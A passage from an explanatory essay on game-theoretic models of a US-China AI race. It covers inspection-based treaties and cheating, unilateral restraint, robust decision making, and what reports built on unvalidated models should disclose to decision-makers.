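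Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. Inspectors discover cheating at a rate of *m* per month, and if they do so in time, both countries race. With a window of *w* months, cheating goes undiscovered with probability e^(−*mw*), so complying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)),

which means that *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Inspections cost each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* cannot exceed 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

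| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

The time available to respond can run out even while the visible gap between the countries stays the same, so negotiators should not judge an agreement's safety by the gap alone. Gan finds that this time shrinks in every variant he tests where there is any to begin with.

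The dates are much less secure because they depend on numbers Gan chose, including the cost of inspections and the risks in the game. He says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. When he replaces the game's risks with those from his simulated takeoff, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than respond, so the leader's threat to restart is not credible. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the agreement holds only until month 0.1, because avoiding a race is worth less.

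Deterrence in this model only makes cheating no better than complying on average. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time.

Gan offers his result as a test for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement that includes a five-year pause from 2035. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest.

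The two estimates differ largely because they assume different limits on the computing power a cheater can use. Gan's cheater secretly runs its entire research programme. In his model, the speed of a country's own research rises with the square root of its computing power, so a cheater limited to 1.5 percent of its chips would work at about 12 percent of its normal speed. Because research capacity doubles every year, the cheater would need three more years of growth to pose the same threat. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, a five-year agreement would then hold until about month 55 instead of month 18.9. If inspectors also prevented the hidden stock from growing, the window would not shrink. Further research on the share of chips a country can hide would therefore be more useful than a more precise estimate of the date.

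Gan's second paper also shows how a rule can backfire if it binds only one country. The table gives the global probability of catastrophe when the leader restrains itself and the follower keeps racing.

| Leader's policy | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
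| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

The ranking of the three middle policies depends on the assumption about the end of the danger. An analyst who modeled only the first column's assumption would recommend the pause, and one who modeled only the second's would recommend the lowest research share.

The monthly limit on risk does badly in both columns, although the AI Futures Project considers such a limit the best regime if a government can run it competently. The project wants development to be slowest late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous but also most useful for safety research. In Gan's model, a late slowdown lets the follower catch up at a very dangerous stage. But his follower never changes its strategy, whereas the project thinks China might adopt similar rules, so Gan and the project disagree about both regulation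 and how a rival would behave.

In the worked example, with 20 and 30 stages left, a rule that binds only the leader lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 to about 12.4 percent, because only the winner's technology can cause one. In Gan's model, both countries' systems are dangerous during the race, so restraint by one side works differently. Changing the follower's speed or the payoffs in the worked example would not reveal this difference.

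### Choosing a policy that fails least badly

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a policy when nobody can agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out for long-term policy in a RAND book in 2003. It reverses the usual order of forecasting first and choosing afterwards:

1. Decision-makers and modellers list the available policies, the uncertain inputs, the possible causal links, and the outcomes they care about.
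2. The program runs every policy under a large number of combinations of inputs and links.
3. The modeller looks for the conditions under which a promising policy fails, using scenario discovery.
4. The decision-makers change the policy to deal with those failures, often by adding a trigger for later action, and test it again.
5. They weigh the remaining weaknesses of each policy against each other.

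A common measure of failure is regret, meaning here how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same scenario. Suppose again that the Careful rule has drawbacks as bad as 5 percentage points of risk. The regulator can also commission a study, with drawbacks as bad as 1 point, that reveals what kind of race it faces, and then impose the rule only if it is worthwhile. The table shows each policy's regret in points, counting both its drawbacks and the risk that remains.

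| Scenario | No rule | Careful rule | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 stages | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 stages, players can react | 0 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 stages, players commit at the start | 2.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 and 30 stages | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest regret | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Without a study, the rule is the safer choice because it loses at most 5 points, while doing nothing can lose 10. The study is better than either if it distinguishes the scenarios. If it doesn't, the regulator has lost 1 point and still has to choose between the first two policies. That is a real possibility because average progress does not reveal the number of stages.

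Lempert and his co-authors reached a similar result in their main example, about economic growth and pollution over a century. The policies that held up best set near-term targets and relaxed them if the costs proved too high.

The method still depends on judgment about which scenarios to include. Adding an absurd scenario can change which policy has the smallest maximum regret, and leaving out a plausible one can make a fragile policy look robust. If the regulator in the example had considered only the first two scenarios, doing nothing would have had zero regret. Decision-makers who expect to disagree about the result should therefore agree on the scenarios before they see how the policies perform.

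### Using a model that nobody has validated

In 1991, the statistician James Hodges asked what a bad model is good for if it is wrong or nobody can check it against reality. His answers included four uses that don't require the model's predictions to be true: keeping track of data, training people, helping them communicate, and suggesting hypotheses.

Another of his uses, well suited to policy disputes, is to choose assumptions that favour one side and see whether it still loses. If it does, its case is weak. For example, someone might claim that one responsible laboratory could make the industry safe by slowing down alone. In Gan's first model, the restrained laboratory cuts its research almost to nothing and never gives in to temptation, and its rivals slow down somewhat in response. The risk still falls only from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule achieves.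 This argument depends on the assumptions being generous, and a critic could reply that a real laboratory might also persuade governments to act, which the model leaves out.

In 2019, Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith warned against relying on unvalidated models. They described "model-land", where researchers test models against other models and treat the results as facts about the world. One way out is to compare forecasts with outcomes repeatedly, as weather forecasters do every day. This is possible for forecasts of AI test scores. The other way is for experts to judge how far the model is likely to mislead. Forecasts of how a treaty would affect a race have to rely on expert judgment because the race happens only once.

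In Gan's second paper, cooperation lasts until "month 18.9", and a reader may assume that the true date is at least close to 19 months. His models draw no random numbers, so they have no sampling error and the decimal place is arithmetically correct, but the figure is not evidence of how long a treaty would last. A narrow confidence interval from a million runs can mislead in the same way.

The usual defense of formal models is that people who reject them still use informal ones. Joshua Epstein argued in 2008 that anyone who imagines how events will unfold is running a model, usually one with hidden assumptions. For example, an official who says that slowing down would let China win assumes that the race has only two players, that the rival would never slow down in return, and that no catastrophe could harm the winner. Writing these assumptions down lets other people question them.

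The reply justifies building the model but not trusting its numbers. A figure from a program can seem to be based on evidence even if the modeller made up the inputs, which makes it harder to challenge than an official's hunch. Officials may also defer to a model because they do not understand it. As a safeguard, the modeller can explain the main reason for a recommendation in a few sentences, without any simulated numbers. In the worked example, each player cuts corners because it expects the other to, so both can gain if neither is allowed to. A decision-maker can then ask whether this describes the companies in question. If the modeller cannot give such a reason, the recommendation may be due to the particular inputs chosen or an error in the program.

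### What a report to decision-makers must disclose

A decision-maker cannot check the program personally, so the report should provide at least the following:

- What kind of claim the report makes, and which decision it is meant to inform.
- Who the players are, what they can do, what they know when they choose, and which players and moves the modeller left out.
- The source of every important input: a measurement, an expert's judgment, the modeller's own assumption, or a value chosen to make the model produce a particular result.
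- Which results follow directly from the assumptions, such as a minimum risk of 5 percent.
- The number of runs and the sampling error, separately from the range that comes from uncertain inputs.
- The input values at which the recommendation changes, and those for which the model has no solution.
- How the policies rank under at least one other plausible model structure.
- What each player gains or loses from the policy, and what happens if one of them cheats.
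- Which of the model's forecasts anyone has compared with events, and where outsiders can get the code.
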